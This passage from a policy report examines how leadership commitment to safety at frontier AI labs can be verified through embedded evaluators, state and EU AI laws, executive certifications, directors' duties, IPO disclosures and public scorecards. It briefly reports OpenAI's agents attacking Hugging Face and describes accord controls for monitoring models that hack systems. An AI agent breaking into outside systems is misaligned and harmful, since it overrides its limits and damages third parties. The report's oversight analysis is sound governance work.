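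Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who quotes these terms, welcomed the programme and its choice of assessors in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but concluded that it does not meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI may not demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may also say publicly when OpenAI declines to attest to something, and a series of such refusals would be informative.

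OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet, that the company expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people outside the approved list. These points are reasonable for a pilot. But all four assessments cover models, tests and monitoring, not executives' decisions, so even excellent reports would provide little evidence of leadership backing.

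### Can six people audit a frontier lab?

Anthropic compares its scheme for giving independent researchers employee-level access to the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established method. He says six people would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents.

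He is probably right about a full audit of the company's models and systems, but a leadership audit is much smaller. METR's first assessment at Anthropic took roughly 140 working days (2.5 people for eleven weeks). If a reviewer needed three days for each of 20 decisions and one day for each of 30 interviews, a leadership audit would take 90 working days. A lack of access is more likely to prevent such an audit than a lack of staff.

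### Following a weak framework

A company can pass a compliance review while following a framework that requires very little, a problem Bromley and Powell described as a means–ends gap. Homewood and colleagues deliberately leave this problem to a separate adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework and its safeguards are good enough. They also suggest that compliance reviewers identify commitments too vague to test. To assess leadership backing, the reviewer should also consult a ledger of the company's promises, since a review of only the current framework would miss any rule that leaders had recently weakened.

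Ajeya Cotra, an AI risk researcher, doubts that the field is ready for auditing. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies do not yet make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify, and that methods for measuring loss-of-control risk remain unsettled. This is a strong objection to certifying a model as safe, but a weaker one to checking leaders' conduct, because a reviewer does not need a mature science of AI risk to establish that a chief executive approved a release before the tests had finished.

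### Who pays and chooses the reviewer

Audit firms have a reason to be lenient with large clients they want to keep, and that reason is stronger for a small firm that depends on one developer. They also have a reason to be strict, since few people would trust an auditor known for leniency. Homewood and colleagues recommend using reviewers who sell no other services to the developer.

A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess. Accenture does not meet that standard. Anthropic funds Accenture's evaluation work directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

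METR's *Featured Research* page says that METR accepts no compensation for this work, although developers provide access and tokens (free use of their models). METR still depends on developers, because it cannot do much of its research if they stop giving it access. A developer could punish a harsh report by inviting another evaluator the next year. That would be harder if the evaluator had a fixed term of several years, or if a regulator chose the evaluator. Illinois law provides for mandatory audits and the White House accord calls for outside auditors, but neither makes the reviewer independent if the company still chooses the reviewer.

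### What secrecy should cover

Developers have legitimate reasons to limit outside access. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Attackers also target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its keys to public AI models in March and probed its systems in May, once trying and failing to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive but treated both incidents as near misses.

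Companies can reduce the risk by logging every file a reviewer opens, keeping the most sensitive documents in a secure room, and vetting reviewers as they vet employees. They can also separate technical secrets from evidence about leaders. A thief could use details of a model's architecture or of a weak security system, but would gain nothing from learning that an executive approved a release the day before receiving the recommendation on it. Findings about leadership should therefore need fewer redactions than technical findings, and a company that removes them on security grounds should have to explain why.

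Legal risk is the more likely reason for removing them. A report that leaders knew of a danger and did nothing could help establish negligence in court, as Homewood and colleagues note. This gives executives a motive to restrict the review and employees a motive to say less to the reviewer. Private interviews and written protection from retaliation help employees speak openly. To give executives less reason to restrict the review, the reviewer could give the full findings to the board and a regulator and publish only the grades, including any "access refused".

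### Conduct without motive

Auditors cannot observe intent, so a chief executive who delays a release only because an auditor will read the file gets the same grade as one who delays it for fear of what the model could do. The difference matters if the audits stop or the company changes its framework, because a leader who was acting only to satisfy the auditor then has no reason to continue.

Repeating the review over several years helps, because it is harder to feign commitment through several difficult launches than through one. The report should still state only what the records support. For example, it can say that the chief executive delayed two releases after failed tests, but not that she is committed to safety.

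## Laws, signed certifications and personal liability

Outside reviewers see only what a developer agrees to show them, and a developer that misleads them usually risks little except its reputation. Laws can let a regulator or court order a company to produce records and fine it for false statements about safety. Some laws outside AI also require a named executive to sign a statement, and can hold that executive personally liable if it is false.

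A statement that is risky to sign falsely is better evidence than one that carries no risk, such as a public pledge. Suppose that chief executives had to sign a statement that their company had followed its safety framework all year, and that a false signature could end their careers. If 90 percent of executives at compliant companies would sign, but only 30 percent of those at noncompliant ones, a signature would raise an observer's belief in compliance from 50 to 75 percent (0.90 / 1.20). The 30 percent would soon rise if leaders learned that nobody checked.

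### What the AI laws require

| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | What it requires of leadership |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | The Act is binding and the Code voluntary | Manage systemic risk; the Code also divides up the responsibility |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish and follow a framework that covers internal governance |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Much the same as SB 53 |
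| Illinois's SB 315 | Audits begin in 2028 | Undergo an annual audit |
| California's AB 1405 | Signed into law | Nothing directly, since it concerns auditors |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Set up a board committee and hire an external auditor |

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. Meta declined to sign the Code of Practice, so it has to show compliance another way.

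The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and any other information it needs to assess compliance. It can also evaluate models itself and order companies to restrict or withdraw them. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for incomplete or misleading answers.

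The Commission's power to demand information is probably more useful for judging leaders than the fines are. The Commission can use it to obtain records of what the people responsible for managing risks did. But under Article 91 of the Act, a company's lawyers may answer on its behalf, and the company is responsible if the answer is misleading, so the chief executive never has to read it.

SB 53 places its main duties on developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe the "internal governance practices" that ensure the company follows it, but the law does not specify those practices or require an executive to be responsible for them.

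The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about whether the company complies with its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. This makes a broken promise a violation of state law. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, which helps anyone tracking its promises. The company can still weaken the framework.

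Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under these provisions, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes that in in less than eleven minutes, so the publicity and the lawsuit would hurt it more than the fine.

New York's legislature passed a stricter version of the RAISE Act in June 2025, which required developers to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating amendments that brought it close to SB 53. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Act also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers, so New York will have specialist staff following the subject long-term.

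Illinois adds a requirement that developers undergo recurring audits. How much these audits reveal about leaders will depend largely on whether the auditor examines decisions as well as documents. California's AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the state's new laws as creating a validation process for these auditors. The register may keep out unqualified auditors, but it does not by itself require any developer to hire an auditor.

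### The White House accord

President Trump and six technology executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, attended the meeting but did not sign.

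The accord is somewhat better evidence of personal backing than the Seoul commitments, which named no individuals. OpenAI is the exception, because Sam Altman, who decides on its releases, was absent. His absence may mean little, since he was giving a keynote speech at OpenAI's developer conference that day, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

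The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text. Each company agrees to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment, and ensure that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and has problems fixed.
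3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that oversees the work, receives the auditors' reports and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The fourth is the most relevant to leadership, because it gives directors a source of information besides the executives. But the accord does not give the committee power to stop a release or require anyone to publish the reports. The auditor also checks only whether the monitoring software works as intended, so a company would pass even if its chief executive overruled the safety advisers on every launch. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord sets no single testing method and no common, government-appointed auditor.

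Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism. The signatories wrote only that "it may make sense" to turn the steps into law over time. Amodei told reporters the accord was "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

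A voluntary promise can acquire legal weight. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) argues that such commitments can gradually shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. A court could then hold a careless developer to that standard. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can also act against a company that misleads consumers about what it does. It is already investigating several AI companies, and Baker Botts expects it to compel executives to testify and hand over documents, which could tell outsiders far more about leaders than the accord will.

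The White House has since added deadlines. Trump announced a federal task force on 4 October, and Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that it had adopted its charter by mid-October. Its members met the signatories on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim to" have the board committee meet by the January date to review compliance.

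If a company has no suitable committee yet, its executives may choose the auditor a month before the directors first meet. American law on financial audits prevents this by making the board's audit committee responsible for appointing and paying the auditor. Anyone checking the accord in February should ask who selected each auditor and whether the auditor can meet the committee without executives present.

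### Does any AI law require an executive to sign?

None of these AI laws appears to require a named executive to certify, at personal risk, that the company followed its safety framework. California's vetoed SB 1047 came close. It would have required developers to send the attorney general a statement of compliance signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. Under an early draft, lying in that statement would have been perjury, but the bill's author removed the criminal penalty in August 2024. The later SB 53 has no signature requirement.

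The New York department that will oversee the RAISE Act already regulates cybersecurity at banks and insurers. Every April, a firm's highest-ranking executive and its chief information security officer must sign either a certification that the firm materially complied with the rules in the previous year or an admission that it did not, which identifies the failures and gives a timetable for fixing them. An AI regulator could copy this choice, because it lets executives sign a truthful statement even when their firm has not complied.

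### Corporate accounts and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

The best-known executive certification comes from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 302 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a public company to sign every quarterly and annual report and certify that they have read it, that to their knowledge it contains no material falsehood, and that the accounts fairly present the company's finances. They also accept responsibility for the company's internal controls and state that they have evaluated those controls and told the auditors and the audit committee about serious weaknesses and any fraud involving managers.

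Section 906 adds a shorter certification with criminal penalties. An executive who knowingly signs a false one faces up to ten years in prison and a $1 million fine, or up to twenty years and $5 million if the act was wilful.

The part of section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act that would transfer best to AI is the requirement that executives certify they have evaluated their company's internal controls. A chief executive can say whether the required tests took place and whether the board was told about failures, even though they cannot guarantee that a model is safe. Certifying the controls would also make it harder for the executive to claim ignorance of a problem, because they would already have claimed to have evaluated the system meant to report it to them.

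Evidence on the effect of the signatures is mixed. In the summer of 2002, regulators ordered the leaders of more than 900 large companies to certify their recent accounts. Hirtle (2006) studied 42 bank holding companies among them and found that their share prices rose when they certified. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007) found no comparable effect across a much larger group. Investors may learn more from a signature at a bank because outsiders find banks' accounts hard to judge. If so, a signature might also be informative about an AI developer.

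Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) found that after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, companies manipulated their earnings less through accounting entries but more through business decisions, such as cutting research spending to reach a profit target. The study cannot isolate the effect of the signed certifications, because the Act changed many rules at once and followed famous scandals. But it suggests that leaders who have to certify that their AI company ran every required test could evade the certification by shortening the list of required tests.

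Prosecutors have also found the criminal provision difficult to use, because it is hard to prove what a chief executive knew. Richard Scrushy, who ran the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to face charges under it. Five of the company's former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to fraud, but a jury acquitted Scrushy in 2005 after he said they had deceived him.

### Mark Zuckerberg's privacy certifications

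In July 2019 Facebook, now Meta, settled FTC allegations that it had violated an earlier privacy order. It paid $5 billion and accepted a new 20-year order. Mark Zuckerberg and the company's compliance officers must each certify every quarter that the required privacy programme is in place, and every year that the company complies with the whole order. A false certification exposes them to civil and criminal penalties. The order also created an independent privacy committee of the board, which must approve the appointment or removal of compliance officers, and required regular outside assessments.

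This is close to a complete system for checking leadership backing, and it applies to Meta, which now signs AI pledges, but its results have been disappointing. In May 2023 the FTC alleged that Meta had failed to comply fully with the order and had misled parents about a messaging service for children. The FTC also said the outside assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme. Meta called the action a political stunt and contested it. Zuckerberg had been certifying compliance for much of this period, yet the FTC has announced no penalty against him for a false certification.

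Zuckerberg may have believed what he signed, since a programme can exist while working badly. But outsiders learned about the weaknesses from the assessor and the FTC, not from the signatures. The two commissioners who voted against the settlement had objected that it let Zuckerberg escape accountability for his past decisions. A certification requirement can let a leader avoid an investigation of past conduct in exchange for a promise to be responsible in future.

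### Britain's Senior Managers Regime

British financial regulators rely less on periodic signatures than on deciding in advance who is responsible. The Senior Managers Regime began with banks in March 2016 and now covers most financial firms. Each senior manager needs the regulators' approval. The firm gives the regulators a statement of each senior manager's responsibilities, and larger firms also provide a map showing how these responsibilities fit together. If the firm breaks a rule, regulators can penalise the manager responsible for that area, but they have to prove that the manager didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it.

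Such a map would show which executive is responsible for a given release, which Google DeepMind's councils leave unclear. It would also make a quiet transfer of responsibility visible, because the firm would have to file a new map.

Two cases show how the regime works. In 2018 regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, about £640,000 for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower, but he kept his job. In 2023 they fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620. TSB had moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018, and many of them could not use their accounts. Abarca had relied on a supplier's assurance that it was ready without checking it thoroughly enough. An AI executive who approves a release because a team reports that testing "went fine" would make a similar mistake.

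Penalties against senior managers have been rare. In a 2020 review, most firms told regulators that the regime had improved behaviour, but firms have an obvious reason to say this to their regulator.

### The directors' duty of oversight

Directors can be personally liable even without signing anything. Most large American companies, including Anthropic, Alphabet and Meta, are incorporated in Delaware, where directors must make a good-faith effort to oversee the company. The rule comes from the *Caremark* case of 1996, and the state's supreme court restated it in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Directors breach the duty if they utterly fail to set up a system for reporting problems, or if they have one and consciously ignore the reports it produces.

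The judge in *Caremark* called a claim that directors failed in their oversight possibly the hardest theory in corporate law on which a plaintiff could hope to win. The plaintiff has to show bad faith, so a poor oversight system is not enough. A board that receives a quarterly safety briefing, asks a few questions and approves everything would probably avoid liability.

Courts have been less forgiving about risks central to the business. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, sold products contaminated with listeria in 2015, and three people died. Its board had no committee or regular process for food safety, and in 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder's case proceed. In 2021 a lower court allowed a similar claim over Boeing's oversight of aircraft safety. Boeing's directors settled for $237.5 million, but insurers paid it, so the directors themselves mainly suffered embarrassment. A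 2023 decision about McDonald's extended the duty of oversight to executives within their own areas.

The new AI laws may strengthen these claims. Delaware courts usually treat a failure to foresee business risks as poor judgement, but they treat a failure to monitor legal compliance more seriously. Before SB 53, a developer that ignored its own safety framework might have been taking only a business risk. Doing so now breaks the law, so directors need a way to find out if it happens.

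The duty also produces evidence, such as minutes and board papers, which Delaware shareholders with a proper reason can inspect before they sue. But amendments in 2025 mostly limited this right to formal records, so an adviser's objection in a private message would normally stay hidden.

### What a stock-market listing adds

When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, Amodei became subject to the Sarbanes-Oxley certification requirement. Zuckerberg, Pichai and Musk already sign these certifications for their companies. Each certification covers the whole report, including any material statement about safety. No AI law comes closer to requiring a chief executive's signature on a safety practice. If Anthropic's annual report says that the company tests each model before release, Amodei will personally certify that, to his knowledge, this is true.

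Investors who bought shares in the offering can also sue the company over a material misstatement in the prospectus, without proving that anyone intended to deceive them. Directors and the executives who signed can be liable too, unless they reasonably investigated the facts. This makes claims in the prospectus more credible than the same claims in a blog post. For example, NDTV Profit's *97 Pages Of Doom* reports Anthropic's statement that it limited the release of its Mythos model because of the model's cyber capabilities and may have given up revenue by doing so.

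But securities law protects investors, who mainly need to know what could hurt the share price. People Matters' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* counts 93 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's 335-page IPO filing. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, argued that AI companies should have to publish a second prospectus about the risks to everyone else. These incentives can also lead a company to hide good intentions. thezvi thinks Anthropic used the filing to play down both the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, perhaps to look like a normal company.

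A long list of warnings does not protect a company that presents something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2018 Alphabet told investors that its risks had not changed, although an internal memo had warned senior leaders about a flaw exposing users' data. A federal appeals court let the investors' lawsuit go ahead in 2021, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million. Investors could make the same argument against an AI developer that warned its agents "could" break into other companies when its executives knew they already had.

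Vague statements carry less legal risk. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), another appeals court dismissed a suit over a health insurer's claims that it took compliance seriously, because no reasonable investor would rely on such general language. A company's lawyers will prefer "we are committed to safety" to "we test for 20 business days", although only the second is useful to anyone checking.

Listing also makes it easier to enforce Anthropic's public mission. Shareholders of a Delaware public benefit corporation can sue if directors fail to balance profit against the public benefit, but only if they own at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, at least $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the valuation of about $1.4 trillion that NDTV Profit gives for the top of the price range, 2 percent would be about $28 billion. Many investment funds can meet the $2 million threshold.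 Winning would still be difficult, because courts accept almost any informed and rational decision about that balance by directors without a conflict of interest.

OpenAI remains private. According to Basu, Altman said in September that the company would delay its public offering until it could "make confident safety decisions". The delay spares OpenAI pressure from public shareholders, but it also postpones when Altman has to sign the certifications required of a public company's chief executive.

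### Does liability produce safety or paperwork?

Critics of personal liability argue that it encourages executives to protect themselves. A chief executive who has to certify compliance will ask each deputy to certify too, and the deputies will ask their own staff, as commonly happens with public companies' accounts. Hundreds of people may then sign, each relying on the people below them, which is the "logic of confidence and good faith" that Meyer and Rowan described. Lawyers may also advise staff to write down fewer concerns, or to send them through legal counsel to keep them privileged. Complying can also be expensive, and in 2025 the British government proposed to halve the burden of its Senior Managers Regime.

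The worry is especially serious for AI because companies write their own frameworks. A law that punishes a developer for breaking its framework gives it a reason to promise less, and leaders who can be penalized for knowing falsehoods may avoid finding out whether their statements are true. Both problems are smaller for financial accounts, whose rules come from outside the company.

Still, many developers lack this paperwork. Outsiders need it to trace a release, and executives who want to protect themselves have good reason to keep it. It also helps subordinates, because an evaluator can refuse when a manager asks them to sign that testing was complete, and the refusal leaves a record.

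The wording of the certificate probably matters more than the size of the penalty. A general statement such as "Our company complied with its framework in all material respects" encourages the chief executive to get a legal opinion and sign. A better certificate would require the chief executive to list every major release in the period and, for each release, the date they read the safety recommendation, any advice they rejected and any required test the company skipped. A regulator could compare each entry with the company's records. The law should also require the signer to make reasonable inquiries, so that ignorance is not a defence, and penalise concealment much more heavily than an admitted failure.

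The remaining weakness is that companies write their own frameworks. A regulator could reduce this weakness by setting a few minimum tests and staffing rules that companies cannot remove, though legislators would have to update them often as models change.

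## Public scorecards of frontier labs

Unlike regulators, who can demand a developer's records, most people who want to judge its leaders can read only what the company and the press have published. Several organisations turn this material into scores. They choose indicators, such as whether a company publishes its whistleblowing policy, and collect documents on each. Some also send the companies a survey. Experts then score the evidence, and the organisation averages the results. The organisations do not need a company's permission, so they can score companies that would refuse an audit.

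### The AI Safety Index

The fourth and apparently latest edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from AI, gathered evidence until 3 June and sent each company a 35-question survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it, but Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not.

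Seven outside experts in machine learning and AI governance graded the companies against written standards, not against one another. Each graded only the domains that matched their expertise. The institute averaged their grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain scores. An A is worth 4.0 points, a B 3.0 and an F 0.

| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Governance and accountability, July 2026 | Safety frameworks, July 2026 |
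|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | B | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C- | C |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | D- | D- |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 | F | F |

The overall numbers are safer to use than the overall letters. The institute's table gives OpenAI a C, while its text gives a C+. OpenAI's score had fallen by only 0.03, to just below 2.3, the value of a C+. If five reviewers graded each domain, one of them could cause that drop by marking OpenAI a full letter lower in one of the six domains (1/5 × 1/6 ≈ 0.03).

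Scores for companies that publish little are especially unstable. DeepSeek scored 0.37 in the Future of Life Institute's July 2025 edition, rose to 1.02 that December and then fell to 0.47. It published no safety framework during that time. The indicators and the panel changed somewhat between editions, and when a company has published almost nothing, its grade depends heavily on how reviewers treat missing information.

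The evidence also ends a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so the grades don't reflect the attack, the training pauses that followed or the arrival of embedded evaluators.

### What the governance grades cover

Three of the four indicators behind the governance and accountability grades, which seem most relevant to leadership, concern whistleblowing: how much of the company's policy is public, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated people who spoke up. The fourth covers legal structure and ownership. Its entries for Google DeepMind and Meta contain little beyond the fact that each is a for-profit company, and they do not cover what the directors review.

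Anthropic earned its B for a legal structure intended to protect its mission, a published whistleblowing policy and no recent retaliation case on record. OpenAI also has an unusual structure and a published policy, but reviewers thought its record did not match the policy. They cited its dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister, an executive who had opposed a planned erotica feature in ChatGPT. OpenAI gave an unrelated reason for the dismissal. Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy and faces retaliation complaints. Meta lost credit for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former director.

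The lower grades are harder to interpret. Alibaba received a D- and Z.ai an F, even though the institute lists a case of retaliation at Alibaba and found none reported at Z.ai. In the Alibaba case, the company dismissed an employee in 2021 after she publicly accused her manager of sexual assault. Alibaba probably scored higher because it has a public code of ethics that mentions whistleblowers, while Z.ai skipped the survey's whistleblowing questions. Reviewers disagreed about how to treat a company with no policy and no known incidents.

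The reviewers considered who can stop a release under a separate domain, safety frameworks. They criticised OpenAI for letting its leaders override the Safety Advisory Group and Google DeepMind for its unclear decision rights, and noted that Meta's framework gives its board no power over deployment. These comments are more useful than the governance grade for judging leadership, and a reader can check each one against the published framework.

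The letter grades can hide changes in what leaders have promised. Between December 2025 and July 2026, Anthropic removed its pledge to pause. One reviewer wrote that this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B-, and its governance grade rose from B- to B. The reviewers praised the new framework's detailed thresholds and its provisions for outside review. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell whether the average rose because reviewers thought these additions outweighed the lost pledge or because the panel had changed.

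### Leaders' speeches and their companies' lobbying

The Future of Life Institute's finding most relevant to leadership backing is that the reassuring public messages of leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverged from their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. The institute concluded that stated commitments were an unreliable guide to safety practice.

Reviewers noted that Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, expresses concern about AI risk in public, but they called Google's political conduct "largely uncooperative on policy". They faulted OpenAI for opposing California's SB 53, for reversing its position on Illinois legislation within a month, and for its connection to Leading the Future. xAI had said almost nothing about most policy questions, though Elon Musk personally supported SB 1047.

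These gaps do not reflect equally on every leader. Hassabis runs one part of Google and may have little control over its lobbyists, so Google's conduct could reflect a lack of power rather than a lack of sincerity. Musk controls xAI, so a lack of power would not explain its conduct. To tell the two explanations apart, an outsider would need to know who approved each lobbying position and what the safety leaders advised.

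The finding had limited effect on the grades. It appears in the information-sharing domain, where OpenAI and Google DeepMind both received a B-, one of their best results. Only one of that domain's ten indicators covers engagement with safety laws. The others include publishing a model's standing instructions, signing voluntary agreements, answering the institute's own survey and having leaders who publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks. A chief executive can therefore raise the company's grade by making the kind of statement the reviewers considered unreliable.

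### SaferAI's framework ratings

SaferAI, a French risk-management non-profit, grades only what companies write in their safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria drawn from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each of the 780 scores, the researchers published the supporting quotation, their reasoning and a suggested improvement. A company can therefore dispute a specific judgement, which it cannot do with an averaged letter grade.

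In SaferAI's ratings, Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A score of 0 percent means that a company's framework does not mention a practice, and 100 percent means that it addresses it in an exemplary way, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), which covered an earlier round of the ratings. Anthropic's score therefore does not mean that it does a third of the necessary safety work.

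SaferAI's median score was 20 percent for governance and zero for having a dedicated executive risk officer. Only Anthropic documented a similar position. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. METR had found that all twelve frameworks it compared addressed accountability, but it recorded only whether the subject appeared, while SaferAI graded how far each framework went. A framework that promises oversight "as appropriate" easily counts as addressing accountability in METR's comparison but scores poorly in SaferAI's ratings.

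Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company matching the best competitor on every criterion would score 51 percent overall and 75 percent for governance. Most companies could therefore score much higher by adopting practices that their competitors have already put in writing, which is a good reply to any executive who says that stronger commitments are impractical. But a company could also game the ratings, because copying a competitor's paragraph about audits takes almost no effort unless an auditor checks compliance. SaferAI acknowledges that documented commitments may not reflect actual practice.

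The two scorecards are not fully independent. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its safety frameworks domain, but had its own reviewers assign the grades. Anthropic's first place in both is therefore weaker confirmation than two independent rankings would be.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from fifteen AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a study by a university team, tested whether the sixteen companies had kept them. The team divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and used only evidence the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, not leaks, journalism or outside analysis. Two researchers separately scored each company on every indicator. They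 agreed on 76 percent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average company scored 53 percent. OpenAI led with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73), with Apple last at 13.

The indicator on whether a company empowers its trust and safety team comes close to measuring leadership backing. To pass, a company had to identify the team and show that it had adequate resources, authority to address risks, or both. Only Google and Inflection AI passed. Both had made the team's assessments part of their pre-launch process and authorised the team to block malicious users. OpenAI and Anthropic failed, while Inflection passed despite an overall score of 37 percent, so the overall ranking was a poor guide to results on this indicator. The indicator is also limited because trust and safety teams mainly deal with misuse of products, and a fail may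 mean only that the company published no evidence.

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, compared with 45 percent for the eight that signed that September. This resembles Westphal and Zajac's finding that early adopters of executive pay plans were more likely to be sincere than later ones. But the first group included most of the leading developers, which have more staff to write reports and more models to write about, so sincerity is only one possible explanation.

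Wang and colleagues also gave a company credit for a constructive step even if its other conduct contradicted that step. Meta received a pass for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. This rule makes scoring more consistent but makes the results unsuitable for judging leaders, whose priorities show most clearly when two parts of the business conflict.

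### When the evidence is missing

All three scorecards usually treat a practice as absent if the company has not disclosed it. Mistral, for example, says it has a formal whistleblower policy and an anonymous reporting channel, but the policy is not public. The Future of Life Institute gave Mistral 0.5 out of 10 for policy quality. That score is reasonable given what Mistral has disclosed, but the policy itself may deserve a much higher one.

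Graders count unanswered questions against a company because leaving them out would let it raise its score by hiding its worst results. But this also penalises companies that have legitimate reasons for secrecy. Eleven of the sixteen companies in the White House study scored zero on protecting their models from theft, and Wang and colleagues accept that full openness about such defences could weaken them.

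A range would be more accurate than a single score. Suppose a grader marks ten practices out of 10, finds evidence on only six, and gives those six an average of 8. The company's overall score is 4.8 if the other four count as zero and 8.8 if they get full marks. Publishing both figures would let readers distinguish this company, which has a disclosure problem, from one that scores 4.8 with evidence on all ten practices and so has a safety problem.

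Questions that do not apply create the opposite error. The White House study gave companies that made no audio or image models full marks for labelling audio and image content. Anthropic gained four of its 24 points this way. Without those four indicators, its score would fall from 80 to 77 percent (20/26). The drop would be larger for companies with fewer points.

### Weights and averages

The Future of Life Institute lets each reviewer decide how much weight to give each indicator within a domain. Suppose a reviewer gives a company an A for its legal structure and a D on each of the three whistleblowing indicators. The governance score is 1.75 if the reviewer weights all four equally, and 2.5 if legal structure gets half the weight. Either weighting is defensible, and readers aren't told which one a reviewer used.

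Fixed weights would be easier to check but just as debatable, and they would stop expert reviewers from deciding that one serious failure outweighs several good policies. The institute could leave that judgment to reviewers and still publish the spread of grades in each domain. Readers could then distinguish a company that got a C from every reviewer from one that averaged a C with two As and two Fs.

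Averaging the six domains can also hide weak accountability. A company with a B in five domains and an F in governance would score 2.5, enough for second place in the July 2026 edition. Readers are better off checking the domain and indicator that match their question and largely ignoring the total.

### Graders who are also campaigners

The Future of Life Institute campaigns for restrictions on the companies it grades. It organised the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and the October 2025 statement that called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe. One indicator in the index is whether a company has endorsed that statement. An executive could sincerely back a strict safety framework and still reject a prohibition, so the indicator partly measures agreement with the institute.

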